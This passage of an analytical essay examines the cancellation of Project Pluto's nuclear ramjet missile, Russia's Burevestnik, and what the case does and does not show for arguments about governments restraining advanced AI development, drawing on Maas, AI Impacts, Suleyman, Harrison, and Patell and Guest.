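Russia says it is building the missile because of American missile defence. Arms Control Wonk's *Putin's wonder weapons* describes the weapons Putin presented in 2018 as designed to defeat it. The timing is consistent with this explanation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had strictly limited both countries' defences against long-range missiles, and the United States announced in December 2001 that it would withdraw. Russian media date Burevestnik to the same year, and in 2019 a Russian envoy in Vienna linked the weapons work behind the Nyonoksa accident to the withdrawal.

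This is almost exactly Butz's case for Pluto as insurance against a Soviet missile defence, which McNamara's Pentagon rejected. Russia, less sure of its ballistic missiles, later developed a similar weapon for that purpose, which supports the view that Pluto was cancelled mainly because ballistic missiles made it redundant. If the missile's danger alone had been decisive, a change in missile defences should have made little difference.

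The inference is only moderately strong, partly because it uses Russia's motives in this century to explain American motives in 1964. Russia's missile is far smaller than SLAM, and Russia can fly it over its own Arctic territory. Kuhns also stresses that Russia has few real allies, so it had less reason to worry about whom the missile would fly over. A government might therefore reject SLAM as too dangerous and still accept Burevestnik.

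It is also unclear whether Russia needs the missile. CSIS notes that Russia can attack the United States with a significant number of strategic weapons "with or without" its new ones, even allowing for Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence. Kuhns suggests that being the only country with such a weapon may be part of its appeal. If so, Russia revived the idea as much out of fear and a desire for prestige as to fill any real gap in its forces, and it was convenient to blame the Americans.

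The United States faced a milder version of the same problem when the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in the 1960s. It responded by putting several warheads on each ballistic missile, not by reviving Pluto. A stronger incentive to get past defences does not automatically lead a country to revive a particular weapon, especially when there is a cheaper way to get past them.

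### How long restraint held

The length of the pause depends on which event ended it. Counting from 1964, it lasted about 37 years if Russia's programme began in 2001, 52 if it ended with the first reported tests, and 61 if it ended with the flight of October 2025. The United States has now abstained for 62 years.

A favourable reading is that the United States' decision, made without a treaty or inspectors, helped to keep such weapons out of the air for about half a century. This was valuable even if it did not last, because the world avoided decades of test flights and probably some crashes, and the Soviet Union had no American missile to match. A less favourable reading is that neither superpower wanted the weapon while it was confident that its ICBMs would get through, and that Russia returned to the idea when it became less confident. In that case, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty may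 have done more than the cancellation to prevent the weapon, by limiting the defences that would have made it useful.

The timing fits the less favourable reading better, but the two readings are compatible, and the evidence cannot show how much each contributed. Measuring that would require a period when the United States badly wanted a nuclear-powered missile and still refused to build one, and there has been none since 1964. It would also help to know whether Soviet leaders paid any attention to Pluto's cancellation. The knowledge has not been lost. Hecla and Kemp found that most of the current literature on unmanned nuclear-powered aircraft comes from China, although all the papers they found from 2018 to 2026 are computer studies, with no public sign of experiments.

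## How the case is used in arguments about restraining AI

Project Pluto is cited in debates about AI largely because of a single phrase in *Paths Untaken* (2022). Matthijs Maas, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote the essay for a Verfassungsblog series on law and the long-term future. He asked whether governments could hold back advanced AI if they came to believe that nobody could make it safe, but left open whether they should.

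### Maas's argument

The essay starts from the common pessimistic view that no state or company will give up advanced AI alone, because the technology could bring large military and economic advantages and a less scrupulous rival would carry on. On this view, a joint ban would also be hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce.

Maas replies with a long list of technologies that governments delayed, dropped or never built, although many people thought them inevitable. Soviet officials stopped OGAS, an early version of the internet. The United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect its radio communications, then abandoned the scheme. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

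Maas argues that such cases are easy to miss because weapons that were never built get little attention, while people remember the arms races. People who do come across such a case tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas concludes that states have shown more restraint than one would expect from their self-interest, and that people should therefore be somewhat less pessimistic about AI.

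Pluto illustrates the point about memory well. Its reactor passed its ground tests, and Butz wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine in July 1964 that the programme was "not a victim of failure", yet a flying nuclear reactor sounds like something engineers must have found impossible. The case supports the conclusion much less, since a government that drops a weapon because it already has others that do the job is following its self-interest.

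### Pluto's part in the essay

Maas mentions "nuclear ramjet-powered cruise missiles" once, in a list entry that also covers other exotic ways of delivering nuclear weapons and three space-based missile defence projects. Maas attributes the whole entry to "concerns over risks and treaty commitments".

No treaty banned Pluto, so the treaty part of this explanation does not fit it. That part fits the missile defence projects better, since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted such systems. Worries about flight tests and allied territory give the risk part some support, but the best-documented reason for the cancellation is that ballistic missiles had made Pluto redundant. Maas acknowledges elsewhere in the essay that some projects ended because officials thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and Pluto belongs mainly in that group. The list's explanation for the end of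 nuclear-powered aircraft, "risk concerns and costs", would also have suited Pluto better than the one listed for it.

One doubtful attribution does little harm to an essay with dozens of examples, but it matters more when somebody cites Pluto alone as evidence that fear of a weapon's dangers can stop the weapon.

Maas presented the list as unfinished. In comments on the online forum LessWrong, he described a longer version with about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed "much further analysis". He subjectively rated each case on how strong the restraint was and how well it carried over to advanced AI. He does not appear to have published a fuller account of Pluto since. Even a well-researched list of 160 cases would not show how often restraint happens, because that also depends on how many tempting technologies states built. Nuclear weapons programmes are one of the few entries for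 which Maas gives both the total and the share abandoned.

His conclusions are cautious too. He writes that being less pessimistic about AI does not mean being very optimistic, that the history offers no "blueprint for a reliable policy path", and that restraint is a backup in case other approaches fail.

### The objection about cost and performance

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Maas also posted the essay, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objected that it did not separate cases decided by culture or historical accident from those decided by technology, economics or military value. Gietelink Oldenziel's example was the electric car, whose decline in early twentieth-century America Maas attributes partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel thought poor batteries were a far likelier cause, and pointed out that the energy batteries store per unit of weight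 rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

Maas gives a partial answer in the Verfassungsblog essay, conceding that motives are hard to establish and claiming only that "in a few cases" officials held back out of real concern about risks, treaties, their country's standing or public pressure. If so, the argument depends on those few cases, and on present evidence Pluto is not one of them.

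Pluto still partly supports Maas's argument. The Air Force and many members of Congress wanted the missile that McNamara rejected, so its military value did not settle the matter by itself. A different Secretary of Defense might well have paid for flight tests. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that states automatically build any weapon that works, though it does not show them giving one up out of conscience.

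### Was Pluto a temptation that somebody resisted?

Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. Pluto fits this definition in practice, since the United States never revived it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect it. The project aims to find out when ethics, or concern for other people, can overcome a large incentive.

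Whether Pluto's cancellation counts as restraint depends first on who is supposed to have shown it, and nobody on record both badly wanted the missile and chose to give it up. The Defense Department refused the flight tests, but it saw little extra value in the missile and so was hardly tempted to build it. The Air Force wanted the missile and did not give it up voluntarily, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also wanted it.

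The proposed motives do not fit AI Impacts' definition of a resisted temptation well either. Danger to allied countries comes closest, although the United States needed its allies and would have suffered from harming them. A missile loose over Las Vegas would have killed Americans. According to Chapman University's account, officials worried that a Soviet copy would leave the United States vulnerable to a weapon nobody could stop, which is a worry about harm to their own country. Even if a document proved that officials thought the missile "too provocative" for this reason, Pluto would still not meet the definition.

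But the case might then be more relevant to AI, because a developer who loses control of a dangerous AI system would suffer along with everyone else. The developer would not have to care about others to show restraint, but would have to believe in the danger.

Pluto does not appear in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list last updated in October 2023. The three cases the group had investigated by then were geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The list includes "various weapons" among the plausible cases not yet investigated. It also includes Excalibur, one of the missile defence projects that share an entry with nuclear ramjets in Maas's list, but under a separate heading for other apparent failures to pursue self-interest.

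Even in the cases that have been investigated, it is uncertain how tempted anyone was to pursue the technology. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but it is unclear how much of this any one actor could have captured. The uncertainty is greater for Pluto, which had only one possible customer.

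### Suleyman's view and Harrison's criteria

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, takes nearly the opposite view to Maas in *The Coming Wave*. Charlie Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, quotes the book's claim that "proliferation is the default" for general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave in. Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a possible exception, partly because they are so hard to make.

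Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* argues that technologies with many uses tend to spread and are rarely contained. Pluto's cancellation is weak evidence against this, because a nuclear ramjet had only one use. Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, also suggests that even a narrow military idea can be revived decades later.

Harrison replies to Suleyman that even a temporary pause can be valuable, since a short delay might be enough to make AI safer. Harrison also argues that general-purpose technologies are the wrong comparison, because individual inventors developed electricity and the printing press, whereas a handful of very large companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison therefore compares technologies by the forces driving their development and the motives for stopping them. The case studies, each based on only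 a few hours' research, do not include Pluto, but the criteria are easy to apply to it.

| Harrison's criterion | Pluto in 1964 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Two government agencies and their contractors | A handful of large companies |
| Intellectual value | Some, mainly in reactor materials | High |
| Strategic value | High to its supporters, low to the Pentagon | Very high in the eyes of many governments |
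| Commercial value | Government contracts only | Very high |
| Benefit to the public | None apart from defence | Large and already in daily use |
| Perceived risks | Crashes, noise, radiation, a Soviet copy | Present harms and future loss of control |
| Catastrophic risk | Mainly through nuclear war | Yes, possibly to all of humanity |
| Warning shot | Hiroshima for nuclear weapons, nothing for ramjets | None on the scale of Hiroshima when Harrison wrote |

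Pluto resembles AI in its possible strategic importance and in the fear of future harm. It differs most in commercial factors, which matter a great deal because companies with much to lose will lobby against restraint. Harrison also looked only for cases in which protest might have played a part, and no campaign against Pluto appears in accounts of its cancellation. The reply to Suleyman, that the comparison must match the forces behind AI, is therefore also a reason not to rely on Pluto.

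### Why Pluto was easier to stop

Maas names several features that seem to have helped states give up technologies on their own, and judges them weaker or absent in AI. One is a long path to an uncertain payoff. In mid-1964, Pluto still needed years of expensive flight tests before it could enter service, and even then the missile would have been worth having only if the Soviet Union learned to stop ballistic missiles. The final payoff of AI research is also uncertain, but developers do not have to wait for it, because each new model is useful.

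A second, closely related feature is that Project Pluto had no profitable uses during development. The Tory II-C reactor, mounted on a railway flatcar, had no commercial use. Contractors such as Coors Porcelain, which made ceramic parts for the reactor according to Nevada National Security Sites, earned money from the project only while the government funded it. AI companies, by contrast, sell one model while they develop the next, and the sales help pay for that development.

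Pluto also involved far less money than AI does. Nevada National Security Sites puts the project's total cost at $260 million, somewhat under $3 billion in today's money. AI Impacts put annual AI funding from investors and governments at around $100 billion in about 2023, so all of Pluto cost less than 3% of one year's AI funding at that time.

AI Impacts also found that stopping people from using a technology can slow its development. Nuclear power stayed expensive partly because companies built few plants and so learned little about building them cheaply. Pluto's designers similarly ran short of data without flight tests. AI Impacts is unsure that restricting use would slow AI development, since a laboratory might be able to develop dangerous systems while releasing very little.

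The third feature is a single institution that owns the technology. The American government was Pluto's only customer and controlled both the money and the knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons and the use of nuclear fuel secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites this law as a precedent for restricting research on AI algorithms and chips, and would give the Commission's role to a new research controls division.

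The precedent shows that a government can restrict a whole field of knowledge by law. But in 1946 the American government already held most of what it wanted to control, whereas AI research is spread over many companies, universities and countries. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how world events and changes in AI development could make governments even less able to restrain AI, even if they wanted to.

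Describing Pluto as having a "single owner" is slightly misleading, because the Defense Department could end it by not requesting the missile, and Congress could end it by not funding it. AI is closer to the reverse, since one capable developer can create the technology even if the others refuse.

Maas does not include substitutes among these features, but they may have mattered most. With ICBMs already in service, the United States lost very little by giving up the missile. The decision was also easy to reverse. According to Chapman University, the staff sealed Tory II-C, still fully assembled, in the building designed for taking it apart. If Soviet defences had improved, the engineers would not have had to start from nothing.

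Specialised AI systems could replace more general ones for some purposes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but it is hard to see what could replace a system meant to do almost any mental work. Waiting might also be riskier than it was in 1964. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a small lead in AI might grow into a much larger one, because capable systems help to build their successors. A country that falls behind this way may not be able to catch up by restarting an old programme.

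### Would a rival believe a promise to hold back?

The United States made no promise about Pluto and did not need to, because the Soviet Union was already exposed to American ballistic missiles and would probably have had years of warning between the first flight tests of a very loud missile and its entry into service. A lasting halt to AI development would be different, because each side would want to know that the other had really stopped.

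Patell and Guest study a narrower promise, in which the United States would develop powerful AI but not use it to threaten the survival of other states. They give two main reasons a rival might doubt this promise. By the time it mattered, the United States might be so much stronger that it had little to fear from breaking it. Its leaders, or their aims, might also have changed.

Paying a price in advance does not solve the problem. In simplified form, suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth W to any state, and that an aggressive state also expects to gain G by dominating its rivals later. The two kinds of state will pay an up-front cost c to reassure their rivals under these conditions:

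- peaceful state: c < W
- aggressive state: c < W + G

An aggressive state would accept any loss that a peaceful one would, so rivals cannot learn from this which kind of state they are dealing with. A penalty for breaking the promise could work, but it would have to be larger than G, which might be enormous. Similarly, a short pause by an AI company cannot by itself convince competitors that the company will hold back next time, because one that meant to race later could accept the pause too.

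A promise not to build dangerous AI at all would avoid some of these difficulties, but rivals would have to check it. Patell and Guest explain that rivals would need confidence both that the known systems lack dangerous abilities and that no secret systems exist. Methods for checking the known systems are at an early stage, and ruling out secret ones might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. A nuclear ramjet flying at Mach 3 would be much easier to identify than AI training. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine.

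Patell and Guest still think reassurance could help. Rivals are unlikely to be certain that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, or that the United States would abuse it, so a promise might only have to reduce their fear enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest also note that at times during the Cold War, the United States deliberately arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war. If the missing Pentagon papers show that officials gave up Pluto to avoid alarming the Soviet Union, the cancellation would be another example.
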